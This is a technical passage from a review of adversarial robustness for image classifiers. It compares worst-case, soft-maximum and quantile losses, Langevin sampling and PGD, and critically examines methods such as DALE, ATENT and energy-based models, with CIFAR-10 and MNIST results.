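| Soft maximum, T = 1 | 0.63 | 3.17 |
| Soft maximum, T = 0.2 | 3.62 | 8.62 |
| 1% essential supremum | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 5 | 10 |

The 1% essential supremum doesn't change, however high the rare region is, because the region covers less than 1% of the set. For ρ below 0.1%, the value would rise to the height of the rare region. The L^q norm and the soft maximum depend on both the height and the volume of the region.

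Robey and colleagues prefer the essential supremum because ρ has a plain meaning, while neither q nor T has a clear relation to how robust the trained model will be. They also object that the L^q norm takes too much computation during training, and that the gradient of the soft maximum becomes unstable at low temperatures. Setting ρ = 1/2 gives the median of the loss, which is 0.1 in the example, where the average is 0.293. Robey and colleagues wrongly state that it recovers the average when the perturbation distribution is symmetric, as the uniform distribution is.

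### The Gibbs distribution

The soft maximum has an associated probability distribution, the Gibbs distribution, which gives each perturbation a weight proportional to μ(δ) · exp(L/T). It favours perturbations with high loss, more strongly at low temperatures. In the example at T = 1, the common region has 53% of the weight, the middle one 39% and the rare one 8%. At T = 0.2, the rare region has over 99.9%.

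The two are linked by the identity

soft maximum = max over p of { E_p[L] − T · KL(p‖μ) },

where p ranges over distributions on the perturbation set and the Gibbs distribution attains the maximum. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p departs from μ. If p spreads its weight evenly over a fraction v of the set and μ is uniform, the divergence is log(1/v). The adversary thus gains by moving weight to damaging perturbations and pays a price for concentrating it. At T = 0.2 nearly all the weight sits on a thousandth of the set, at a price of 0.2 × log 1000 = 1.38, and 5 − 1.38 = 3.62.

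The soft maximum is also easier to minimize in one respect, because it is smooth whenever the loss is. Its gradient with respect to θ is the Gibbs average of the gradients at the individual perturbations, and a small enough step against this gradient always lowers it. Mądry and colleagues claimed the same for the true maximum, but their claim fails when several perturbations tie for the highest loss.

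*Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) builds a training method on a Gibbs distribution over perturbed inputs. It penalizes squared distance from the original input instead of setting a hard limit ε. The stated objective is the average loss under the Gibbs distribution, which is 1.23 in the example at T = 1, while the soft maximum is 0.63. But if training holds the drawn samples fixed while differentiating, as PGD training does with δ, it follows the gradient of the soft maximum.

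*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also draws samples from a Gibbs distribution, but weights each one by exp(−L/T). In exact arithmetic, this weight cancels the factor exp(L/T), leaving the plain average under the base distribution. In the example, the result would be 0.293 again instead of 1.23.

### Small volumes in high dimensions

The three-region example makes the rare region look small at 0.1% of the set. In 3,072 dimensions, damaging regions can be smaller by hundreds of powers of ten, and the measures then spread much further apart. For the linear score, one can calculate them directly, with the shift in the score in place of the loss:

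| Measure of the shift | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0 |
| Soft maximum, T = 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% essential supremum | 2.3 |
| Essential supremum, ρ = one in a billion | 6.0 |
| Soft maximum, T = 0.01 | 39.9 |
| Soft maximum, T = 0.001 | 83.7 |
| Maximum | 96.4 |

A classifier could withstand all but a billionth of the perturbations here and still have no protection against a shift of 7. Whether that is good enough depends on where the perturbations come from. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events, which is a reasonable complaint if the perturbations come from sensor noise. But an attacker with access to the gradient can find the worst shift of a linear score in one step, even if only a tiny fraction of the set produces it.

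The soft maximum is close to the worst case only at very low temperatures. At temperature T, it can fall short by as much as T · log(1/v), where v is the fraction of the set that the peak fills. If reaching the peak means moving every pixel in a particular direction, log(1/v) is in the thousands. At such low temperatures, small differences in loss change the Gibbs weights enormously, which is consistent with the instability that Robey and colleagues report.

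### Where PGD stands

Zhang and colleagues suggest that PGD with random restarts samples from an implicit distribution. It does, in that random starts lead to random end points, but the distribution is not a Gibbs distribution at any temperature.

Suppose that in the three-region example 30% of random starts lie on slopes that lead up to the rare peak, and the rest lead to points with loss 2. One PGD run misses the peak 70% of the time, and ten runs all miss it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Uniform sampling finds the peak with probability 0.1% per draw, so it needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. PGD needs nine runs for the same chance, which takes 90 gradients at ten steps per run.

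The 30% depends on which starts lead to which peak, not on the peak's height or volume. PGD with sign steps uses only the sign of the gradient, so replacing L with L², or with any other smooth function that rises strictly with L, leaves every path unchanged as long as rounding doesn't interfere. The same replacement does change the Gibbs weights. Most PGD runs can therefore end on a low, broad hill, and almost none on a much higher peak that few paths lead to. At a low temperature the Gibbs distribution would favour the higher peak, unless that peak were too narrow.

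Sampling from the Gibbs distribution still requires finding the rare region, even once we have its formula. The usual method, Langevin dynamics, follows the same gradients as PGD, with added noise.

### A maximum over distributions

The inner maximization can also be written exactly in terms of distributions:

max over δ in S of L(δ) = max over p of E_p[L(δ)],

where p ranges over all distributions on S. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the right side is never larger. A distribution that puts all its weight on the worst perturbation, known as a point mass or Dirac distribution, has an average equal to the maximum, so the right side is never smaller. PGD training is thus already a search over distributions that considers only point masses.

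The two sides can differ if p must have a density, which rules out point masses. If a loss is 5 at a single point and 2 everywhere else, the maximum is 5, but every density gives an average of 2 because a single point has no volume. The supremum over densities is the essential supremum at ρ = 0, the lowest level that the loss exceeds only on a region of zero volume. Robey and colleagues point out that the L^q norm and the soft maximum also approach this value in the limit, which can be lower than the true maximum.

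For ordinary networks the difference hardly matters. The cross-entropy loss is continuous in the input, so it stays almost as high throughout a small neighbourhood of the worst perturbation, and that neighbourhood has nonzero volume. Similarly, if a wrong label scores strictly higher than the correct one at some δ strictly inside S, it also scores higher at every perturbation close enough to δ. Misclassified perturbations can therefore occupy zero volume only when the wrong label exactly ties with the correct one.

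Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, use the version with densities. They conclude that robust training doesn't require finding worst-case perturbations, because some density solves the maximization. Under a mild condition on the loss, they give it the form

weight of δ proportional to max(0, L(δ) − c),

which removes every perturbation with a loss below a threshold c and weights the others by their excess.

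A one-dimensional loss shows a difficulty with this conclusion. Let L = 1 − |δ| for δ between −1 and 1, with its peak of 1 at δ = 0. Uniform sampling gives an average of 0.5, while the formula gives 0.667 with c = 0 and 0.967 with c = 0.9. The average approaches 1 as c rises, but no density reaches it, because every density puts some weight away from the peak. The supremum of the averages equals the maximum loss, but a sampler can only get close to it by concentrating near the worst perturbation, which is as hard to find as before. The distributional form does provide an objective that is linear in p, even when the loss has many local maxima in δ.

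A similar equivalence holds for the data as a whole. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares adversaries who move each input by at most ε with adversaries who replace the distribution of inputs for each label with another within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε. Two distributions are within that distance exactly when draws from them can be paired so that, with probability 1, each pair is at most ε apart. Replacing the distribution therefore amounts to moving each input by at most ε, possibly at random. The definitions need care for irregular losses, whose worst case may have no well-defined average over the data.

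### Searching over a limited family

In practice, a search can cover only a limited family of distributions, and the choice of family determines how close the result comes to the maximum. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) learn a separate distribution for each input by passing Gaussian noise through a function that keeps the output within ε. They note that maximizing the average loss alone would collapse the distribution to a point mass and bring back ordinary adversarial training, so they add a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. With a uniform base distribution and no limit on the family, the solution would be the Gibbs distribution, with the weight on entropy as its temperature.

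Dong and colleagues found that samples from the learned distributions were about as damaging as PGD examples from random restarts but more varied, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.95 compared with 1.56. They describe the PGD examples as concentrated together, but a distance of 1.56 would not be tight clustering at ε = 8/255, where two uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ set around a CIFAR-10 image are about 1.42 apart.

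Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution to test a model, not to train it. They use mixtures of Gaussians to produce coarse patterns and enlarge these smoothly to the size of the image. On the CIFAR-10 network above, at ε = 16/255, 65% to 84% of correct predictions survived, depending on what information the distribution could use. If the distribution could take any form, the worst one would leave at most the 0.05% that survived PGD.

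Their results also suggest that the search falls short of the true minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the distribution depend on the input cannot raise that minimum, yet more predictions survived the input-dependent distributions (84.2%) than a single distribution shared by all inputs (73.3%).

### Estimating the L^q norm

The L^q norm keeps the base distribution fixed, so estimating it requires no search over distributions, but simple sampling fails when q is large. In the three-region example, 500 random draws all miss the rare region with probability 61%. If they do, the estimate of the norm at q = 100 is about 1.95, while the true value is 4.67.

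Rice and colleagues avoid this with path sampling, a technique that originated in physics. For each t between 0 and q, they define a distribution with weights proportional to μ(δ) · L(δ)^t. This is a Gibbs distribution with log L in place of L and a temperature of 1/t. At t = 0 it is the base distribution, and as t rises it moves towards high losses. Let z(t) be the total weight before normalization, so that the norm is z(q)^(1/q). Differentiating gives

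d/dt log z(t) = average of log L under the distribution at t.

Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the norm as the average of log L along the path. The estimator raises t from 0 to q in equal steps, draws one perturbation at each step, and takes the geometric mean of the losses. In the example with q = 10, the mean of log L at each t rises from −2.00 at t = 0 to 1.60 at t = 10. The average of these means along the path is 0.92, and exp(0.92) = 2.51, as in the table.

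Rice and colleagues draw the perturbations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats δ as the position of a moving particle. The method gives the particle a random momentum, uses the gradient to move it for several steps, and applies a rule to accept or reject the end point so that the samples follow the target distribution. A particle that reaches the edge of the perturbation set bounces back, whereas PGD would project it onto the edge.

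These are their path-sampling estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03, averaged over test images, with the loss that PGD reached in 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Uniform noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

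The network trained on noise has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, but the PGD-trained network has the lowest from q = 100 upward. PGD training also makes the loss nearly constant across most of the perturbation set, but raises the average.

Simple sampling with 500 draws gave an estimate of 1.22 for the ordinary network at q = 1,000. At such a high q, the estimate nearly equals the highest loss among the draws, so the worst of the 500 random perturbations reached a loss of about 1.2, while PGD reached 18.1.

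Even at q = 1,000, path sampling gives a value far below the PGD loss. There are two possible reasons, which can't be distinguished from the averages alone. The first is that perturbations as damaging as PGD's may fill very little of the set. If a fraction v of the set has a loss of at least M, the norm is at least M · v^(1/q). If a single image had the average norm of 4.99 and the average PGD loss of 18.14, such perturbations would fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of the set. That isn't absurd in 3,072 dimensions, where a box two-thirds as wide as the set in every direction fills about 10⁻⁵⁴¹ of it. The second is that the sampler may have missed the high losses, since it drew only 50 perturbations per image.

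Random draws get much of the way to the maximum loss when the perturbation set has few dimensions, which fits the explanation from volume. Rice and colleagues tested this by replacing pixel changes with flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which can be described with only a handful of numbers. For a network with ordinary training, path sampling at q = 1,000 gave 4.89 and simple sampling gave 3.87, while the highest loss they encountered was 5.63.

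Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to minimize the L^q norm, estimating it with either path sampling or simple sampling, using 50 evaluations per example. At q = 1,000, the network's PGD loss was 1.65 with path sampling and 3.49 with simple sampling, compared with 11.65 for ordinary training and 0.27 for PGD training. At q = 10, simple sampling did better, with a loss of 3.72 against 5.01 for path sampling. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed made training difficult, and they leave open how best to estimate the norm while training a deep network.

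## Langevin sampling compared with projected gradient ascent

Langevin dynamics takes the same steps as projected gradient ascent and adds random noise to each one. Write η for the step size on the perturbation, ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and Proj for the return to the perturbation set S. With plain gradient steps, the two updates are

gradient ascent: δ ← Proj[δ + η∇L]

Langevin dynamics: δ ← Proj[δ + η∇L + √(2ηT)·ξ],

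where T is the temperature and ξ is a fresh list of independent standard normal numbers at every step.

The noise scales with √η because random moves partly cancel. Over n steps with a constant gradient, the gradient moves δ by nη∇L, while the noise typically adds up to about √(2nηT) per entry. Halving η and doubling n changes neither amount, so smaller steps follow the same motion in finer detail. If η is small and the run is long enough, the positions visited follow a Gibbs distribution, with weight proportional to exp(L/T).

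### Two limits at low temperature

Setting T = 0 turns the Langevin update into gradient ascent, which stops at a local maximum. As T falls towards 0, however, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the global maximum. The results differ because the limits are taken in a different order. The Gibbs distribution describes an infinitely long run at a fixed temperature, and the temperature is lowered only after that limit is taken. Gradient ascent has no noise from the start, so it can't leave a local maximum however long it runs.

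Suppose the loss has two equally wide peaks with heights 2 and 3, and the easiest path between them passes through a point with loss 1. A run at the lower peak has to give up one unit of loss before it can climb the higher one, and the time this takes grows roughly as exp(1/T):

| Temperature | Gibbs weight on the higher peak | Growth factor of the crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7.4 |
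| 0.2 | 99.3% | 148 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9999% | 490 million |

A temperature that strongly favours the higher peak also makes the lower one hard to leave, so the sampler mixes slowly, meaning that its position depends on its starting point for a long time. A run that stops before it has mixed gives samples from around the nearest peak, much as PGD does.

High dimension makes this worse because it requires a very low temperature. Near a smooth peak inside S, a typical sample's loss is below the peak by about T/2 per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the shortfall is about 1,536T, and keeping it to 0.1 requires a temperature of about 0.000065. At that temperature, the factor for crossing a drop of 1 has more than 6,000 digits. Real networks may have shallower drops. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss dip along straight lines between maxima, but it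 could dip less along a curved path.

### The density behind DALE

In 2021, Robey and colleagues proposed DALE, a training method that uses a Langevin sampler to draw perturbations weighted by their loss. It starts from their formula for the best density, which is proportional to max(0, L(δ) − c) for some threshold c. The formula requires a limit on how concentrated the density may be, which they left out of their formal statement of the result.

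The proof begins by assuming that a best density λ exists. It then adds the constraint ∫λ² ≤ B, with B large enough to allow that density, and solves the constrained problem. The integral measures concentration, since a density spread evenly over a volume v has ∫λ² = 1/v. A best density exists under the constraint and has the stated form, but there is usually none without the constraint, so the proof's initial assumption usually fails.

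In the earlier example, where the loss is L = 1 − |δ| on the interval from −1 to 1, the best density under the constraint has an average loss of 1 − 2/(9B) when B is at least 2/3. This is 0.667 at B = 2/3 and 0.997 at B = 67, and a looser limit always allows a better density. The average loss can equal the maximum loss only if the loss stays at its maximum over a region with nonzero volume.

The limit B therefore has to be chosen, and it acts much like a temperature. Robey and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that the constant γ that scales their density corresponds to a bound on the density's norm, and that the density collapses onto the worst perturbation as γ goes to zero.

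### From the density to a sampler

The threshold c is unknown in practice, so DALE sets it to zero and aims for a density proportional to the loss. Robey and colleagues call this density over-smoothed. In the previous section's three-region example, the average loss under this density is 1.47, compared with a plain average of 0.293 and a maximum of 5.

In high dimensions, a density proportional to the loss can be almost uniform. If a region fills 10⁻¹⁶⁶ of the set, as in the linear example, and its loss is a thousand times the average, its probability is still only 10⁻¹⁶³. An exact sampler for this density would then return little more than random noise.

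Since L = exp(log L), the sampler uses log L in place of L in the Langevin update. In the long run, its density is proportional to L^(1/T), so T = 1 gives the intended density and T = 0.01 gives one proportional to the hundredth power of the loss. The logarithm also helps with plain gradient steps. When a model is very confident and correct, the loss and its gradient are both tiny, but the gradient of log L is ∇L/L, where the two small factors roughly cancel.

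The update in their main text also takes a sign:

δ ← Proj[δ + η·sign(∇log L + √(2ηT)·ξ)].

Here ξ comes from a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution does. The formula comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Laplace-distributed momentum. At T = 0 the noise vanishes, and because the logarithm doesn't change the sign of the gradient, the update becomes the signed step of PGD. PGD is a limiting case of the DALE update, but no temperature turns the density the update is meant to sample into PGD.

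Their pseudocode omits the sign function and adds the noise directly to the step, which makes it a different algorithm from one with the noise inside the sign. Noise inside the sign can only reverse the direction a pixel value moves, and every value still moves by exactly η before projection. If a gradient entry is ten times the noise scale, the chance of a reversal is about 0.002%.

Finite steps also bias the samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo corrects this bias with a Metropolis–Hastings accept-or-reject step, which DALE omits. Robey and colleagues argue that the bias can be made small if the density is log-concave, and give the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example. But a log-concave density has no separate peaks, while the loss of a deep network has many local maxima within a single perturbation set.

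### Whether so few steps sample at all

On CIFAR-10, DALE uses a noise coefficient √(2ηT) of 10⁻⁴, which is small compared with one brightness level (0.0039). Robey and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and found that robustness began to decline above 10⁻⁴. If the noise is added outside the sign, noise alone would take about 50,000 steps to move a pixel value by 8/255, and their experiments used at most 20 steps.

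The coefficient also implies a very low temperature T. If η was 2/255, the step size of the paper's PGD baseline, then T was about 6 × 10⁻⁷. At that temperature, an unlimited run would sample from a density proportional to the loss raised to a power on the order of a million. This is close to searching for the global maximum and far from sampling in proportion to the loss. A run of 20 steps does neither and is almost the same as PGD with a random start.

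Robey and colleagues also compared the perturbations visually by projecting them onto the two directions in which MNIST images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied much less along the second direction than PGD's, which they take as a sign that DALE finds stronger perturbations. However, a projection onto two directions doesn't measure the loss, and one wouldn't expect better sampling to reduce variety.

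### DALE on CIFAR-10

DALE also changes the training objective, minimizing the loss on perturbed inputs while limiting the average loss on unchanged inputs (the clean loss). The weight on the clean loss rises during training while that loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. In the run that Robey and colleagues plot, the weight rose at first and then declined, which shifted training toward robustness.

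They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, some solution of the training problem also nearly meets the limit when tested on new data. Their theorem assumes the exact worst-case loss, so it doesn't cover training on approximate samples.

These are results for ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
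|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed clean-loss weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed clean-loss weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Robey and colleagues stress that DALE, unlike the baselines, exceeds 50% robust accuracy while keeping clean accuracy at about 85%. Their second table lists the same robust accuracy at the limit of 0.8, but only 83.8% clean accuracy. The main claim still holds despite this discrepancy, because the same table lists 85.3% clean accuracy and 50.3% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

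They also conclude that DALE's performance relies on adjusting the weight during training, but the evidence is thin. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives 1.4 points more clean accuracy than the limit of 0.8 and 0.6 points less robust accuracy, so neither setting is better on both measures. The fixed weight also beats PGD training by 2.6 points on clean accuracy and 1.4 points on robust accuracy.

None of these comparisons isolates the noise. DALE differs from the PGD baseline in three ways: the noise, the clean-loss term, and the use of a KL divergence in place of cross-entropy in both the search and the loss on perturbed inputs. The missing experiment would set the noise to zero and keep everything else. Results for different numbers of search steps provide some indirect evidence (DALE has a clean-loss limit of 1.0 here):

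| Search steps | PGD, clean / robust | DALE, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% / 23.7% | 87.2% / 39.0% |
| 3 | 87.7% / 41.5% | 84.0% / 50.2% |
| 10 | 83.8% / 48.1% | 82.2% / 51.2% |
| 20 | 83.0% / 48.3% | 81.0% / 51.4% |

DALE leads in robust accuracy by 15.3 points with one step and by 3.1 points with 20. A single step can't sample from a complicated distribution, so the lead is largest when sampling can contribute least. Going beyond three steps raises DALE's robust accuracy by only about one point. The other two changes are therefore more likely than sampling to account for most of the gain.

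With a fixed weight, DALE has almost the same objective as TRADES, which combines clean cross-entropy with a KL penalty. Robey and colleagues report 80.7% clean and 49.6% robust accuracy for TRADES with the KL term weighted 6 to 1. DALE reached 86.8% and 49.3% with a clean-loss weight of 0.2, a ratio of 5 to 1. Noise this small is unlikely to cause a six-point difference in clean accuracy, so other training details probably matter too. One possible cause is the overall scale of the loss, which is about five times smaller in the DALE run. This changes its balance with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

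The results for DALE cover only FGSM and PGD attacks. In the main comparison, DALE leads PGD training by 0.3 to 3.6 points. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by more than 4 points in Croce and Hein's tests of 43 models, so a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could remove or reverse DALE's lead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the claim that DALE advances the state of the art in both clean and robust accuracy. DALE also takes longer to train, about 423 seconds per epoch versus 288 for PGD.

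### Entropic regularization

ATENT, the method of Jagatap and colleagues, samples from a Gibbs distribution that penalizes distance from the original input x. For an ℓ2 adversary, its update of the perturbed input x′ is

x′ ← x′ + η[∇L + γ(x − x′)] + √(2η)·s·ξ,

where γ sets the strength of a pull back towards x, and s scales the noise. The pull replaces projection. Jagatap and colleagues point out that, apart from the noise, this is gradient ascent on the loss with a penalty on squared distance.

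The same idea failed under the ℓ∞ norm. This norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so the pull toward x acts on one value at a time, even when many others are also far from x. Training with this version didn't converge, and clipping at the last step replaced the pull.

Like DALE, ATENT adds so little noise that it is nearly the same as gradient ascent. The Gibbs distribution in its stated objective has temperature 1, but the experiments use a noise scale of s = 0.001, so in the long run the update would sample at a temperature of s², or one millionth. On CIFAR-10, with η = 0.007, the noise added at each step is about 0.00012, almost the same as in DALE.

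ATENT also averages the loss over the points visited, which should help estimate an average under the distribution. But the running average gives 90% of the weight to the last point and 9% to the one before it. Training therefore depends almost entirely on where the search ends, as in PGD training.

For a wide residual network at ε = 8/255, Jagatap and colleagues report that ATENT reaches 85.7% clean accuracy and 57.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They report 56.8% for early-stopped PGD training, and MART, another variant of adversarial training, reached 57.4%. Rice, Wong and Kolter obtained 57.7% by stopping PGD training early on a network of the same type. The 57.2% for ATENT is its peak accuracy on test images, which slightly favours the method. Jagatap and colleagues found a larger gain on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit of 2, where ATENT reached 77.2% under 40-step PGD, compared with 72.9% for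 PGD training.

They also used ATENT as an attack on their own CIFAR-10 network, with 20 steps for each method. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Limit ε | PGD | ATENT |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| 4/255 | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 59.7% |
| 12/255 | 39.4% | 47.5% |

Jagatap and colleagues describe the two attacks as similar in strength, but ATENT is weaker at every limit and 8 points weaker at the largest. If ATENT's exploration were useful, it should have helped most in a larger set, where a fixed number of gradient steps covers a smaller share of the set. ATENT's plain gradient steps may explain part of the gap, because they shrink when the gradient is small, while PGD's signed steps don't.

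### Learning a distribution instead

Samplers that move through S gradually can mix slowly. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by learning distributions that are easy to sample from.

Fitting such a distribution is difficult because the gradient must be taken with respect to parameters that affect the loss only through random draws. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing random numbers from a fixed distribution and computing δ from those numbers and the parameters. For example, a single entry of δ can be ε·tanh(m + az), where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and m and a are learned. For a fixed z, this entry changes smoothly with m and a, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both. The objective also increases with the distribution's entropy, which can be estimated by averaging the negative log density over the samples.

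Once the distribution is fitted, its draws are independent and each takes almost no compute, so slow mixing is no longer a source of error. The fit is still a gradient search over the distribution's parameters, and it can end at a poor local maximum. The choice of family can also introduce error, because a simple family can't represent several distant peaks without giving weight to the harmless perturbations between them.

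### Weighting samples towards the average

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method also uses Langevin dynamics to sample damaging perturbations, but then reduces the influence of the worst ones. It aims to increase what they call probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under Gaussian noise. They prove a lower bound on this probability that involves the KL divergence between the noise and a distribution with weights proportional to exp(bL), where b is a positive constant.

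The bound is simpler than it looks. When one writes out the divergence, the entropy and the normalizing constant cancel, leaving

probability of an error ≤ (average loss under noise) / (lowest loss at any misclassified input).

This is Markov's inequality. The denominator is at least log 2, so if the average loss under noise is 0.07, at least about 90% of noisy copies keep the correct label. Zhang and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant during training, so they improve the bound by lowering the average loss under random noise rather than the worst-case loss.

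To estimate this average from adversarial samples, their method rescales the weights exp(−bL) to sum to one in each batch. With b = 1, samples with losses of 0.1, 2 and 5 get weights of 86%, 13% and 0.6%. If the sampler returns only perturbations with losses of 3, 4 and 5, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. No weighting can restore the harmless perturbations missing from that batch. The estimate approaches the correct average as the number of proper samples grows, so it relies on mixing, which short runs lack.

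Zhang and colleagues report that their method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that adding the weights to PGD training can improve it too. This is plausible, since the weights shift training from the most damaging examples towards milder ones. These gains are not evidence of better protection against an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

### The classifier's own density over inputs

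Langevin dynamics can also sample from a different target, a probability density over images defined by the classifier itself. JEM, a method that Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, obtains such a density from the logits. If f(x, k) is the logit of label k, it sets

p(x, k) = exp(f(x, k)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability one. Adding over the labels gives p(x) proportional to Σₖ exp(f(x, k)). The energy of x is minus the logarithm of this sum, so a low energy means a high density. Models defined in this way are called energy-based.

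Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, use this density to relate adversarial training to image generation. Cross-entropy is log Σₖ exp(f(x, k)) − f(x, y), so its gradient with respect to the input is

∇log p(x) − ∇f(x, y).

Langevin dynamics follows the first term when it samples from p(x). The second term pushes x away from its true label y, so Wang and colleagues describe PGD as a biased sampler from p(x). PGD starts at a real image and stays close to it, while Langevin dynamics starts from random noise and adds more noise at each step.

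The two terms can largely cancel, and the result can even point against the Langevin term. Take two labels whose logits have input gradients u for the true label and −u for the wrong one:

| Probability of the true label | Langevin term | Full PGD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8u | −0.2u |
| 0.1 | −0.8u | −1.8u |

While the model still predicts the correct label, PGD moves in the opposite direction to the Langevin term and lowers p(x). The two directions match only after the prediction becomes wrong. In this example, PGD can therefore be described as a biased sampler only in the later part of a successful attack.

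Wang and colleagues also compare the updates of θ. Training by maximum likelihood raises the logit f(x, y) on real data and lowers the logits on samples x̂ drawn from the model, with labels ŷ that the model assigns to them. Adding and subtracting ∇f(x̂, y), now with gradients taken in θ, splits the update into two parts:

[∇f(x, y) − ∇f(x̂, y)] + [∇f(x̂, y) − ∇f(x̂, ŷ)].

Averaged over ŷ, the second part equals the gradient of log p(y | x̂). Adversarial training follows this same gradient, with PGD examples in place of samples from the model, and omits the first part. If real images replace the model's samples, the full update becomes ordinary training. Wang and colleagues think this explains why ordinary classifiers generate poor images, since their training never uses inputs away from the data.

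The adversarial training loss does not constrain p(x). Adding the same number a(x) to every logit at x leaves the label probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but it multiplies p(x) by exp(a(x)) before normalization. Two networks can therefore have identical predictions and robustness but very different densities. The KL penalty of TRADES also depends only on label probabilities, so it does not constrain p(x) either, although Wang and colleagues suggest that it does.

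### Images from robust classifiers

Santurkar and colleagues found in 2019 that a robust classifier can generate realistic images. They ran a targeted attack from a random image, raising the probability of a chosen label until a recognizable object appeared. The energy-based account predicts a flaw in this method, because the gradient of log p(ŷ | x) for the chosen label ŷ is ∇f(x, ŷ) − ∇log p(x), and the second term moves the image towards lower density.

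Wang and colleagues tested two alternatives. Conditional sampling drops the second term and adds noise, which gives Langevin dynamics for images of the chosen class. The reinforced version also adds ∇log p(x) with a positive sign. They used two measures of image quality to compare the methods on the robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The Inception Score (higher is better) rises when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID (lower is better), measures how much the features of generated images differ from those of real images.

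| Method | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 9.26 | 56.7 |
| Langevin dynamics | 9.65 | 63.3 |
| Conditional sampling | 9.77 | 56.3 |
| Reinforced conditional sampling | 9.80 | 55.9 |
| JEM | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 9.46 | 3.2 |

Among the methods that target a label, the Inception Scores follow the order the account predicts, but FID hardly changes. The sampling settings may matter more than the extra term, since Santurkar and colleagues had reported an Inception Score of 7.5 for the targeted attack. That attack uses only label probabilities and already produces most of the measured quality, so much of the ability to generate images doesn't depend on p(x).

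Robust classifiers match the diffusion model on Inception Score, but their FID, where lower is better, is about 18 times as high. Wang and colleagues see realistic overall structure with recurring flaws in the details. Inception Score can also favour this kind of method, because it is higher when images are labelled confidently and the method directly raises the score of a label. The starting images also help, because they are drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real CIFAR-10 test images and so already have plausible colours and layout. Generation takes fewer than 50 steps, compared with more than 1,000 for typical diffusion models of the time.

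The same account extends to networks trained without labels, which learn to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. To sample from these networks, Wang and colleagues generate a whole batch at once, using noisy gradient steps that spread the images apart in feature space. On a ResNet-50, this method achieved an Inception Score of 9.61 and an FID of 40.3. PGD-style sampling from the same network did worse on both measures, at 5.37 and 137.7, so not every gradient search samples images well, even on a robust network.

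*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) brings Langevin sampling back into adversarial training. It adds a term for the data density to the usual loss on adversarial examples, and estimates that term with Langevin samples from the model's density. The added term constrains p(x), which ordinary adversarial training leaves undetermined. However, Wang and colleagues describe JEM, which also trains with Langevin samples, as generally less stable than adversarial training.

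The method builds on a comparison of the energies of clean and adversarial examples. *Your Classifier Can Do More* argues that adversarial examples typically lie in regions of high energy, at the edge of the data or outside it. This agrees with the two-label example, where PGD begins by lowering the density. Under robust classifiers, the energies of clean and adversarial examples have nearly identical distributions. The paper interprets this as adversarial training pulling adversarial examples back towards the data. A simpler possible explanation is that the energy is a function of the logits, so if a robust network's logits change little within the perturbation set, its energy changes little too, whether or not p(x) resembles the true density of images.

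## Training and certifying with random perturbations

Noise augmentation is the simplest way to train on random perturbations. Each update draws a fresh perturbation for every training input and lowers the loss on the perturbed input, without any search. Over many updates this minimizes

E[ average over δ from μ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where μ is the base distribution over perturbations. The inner average replaces the maximum in PGD training.

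### What noise augmentation changes

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

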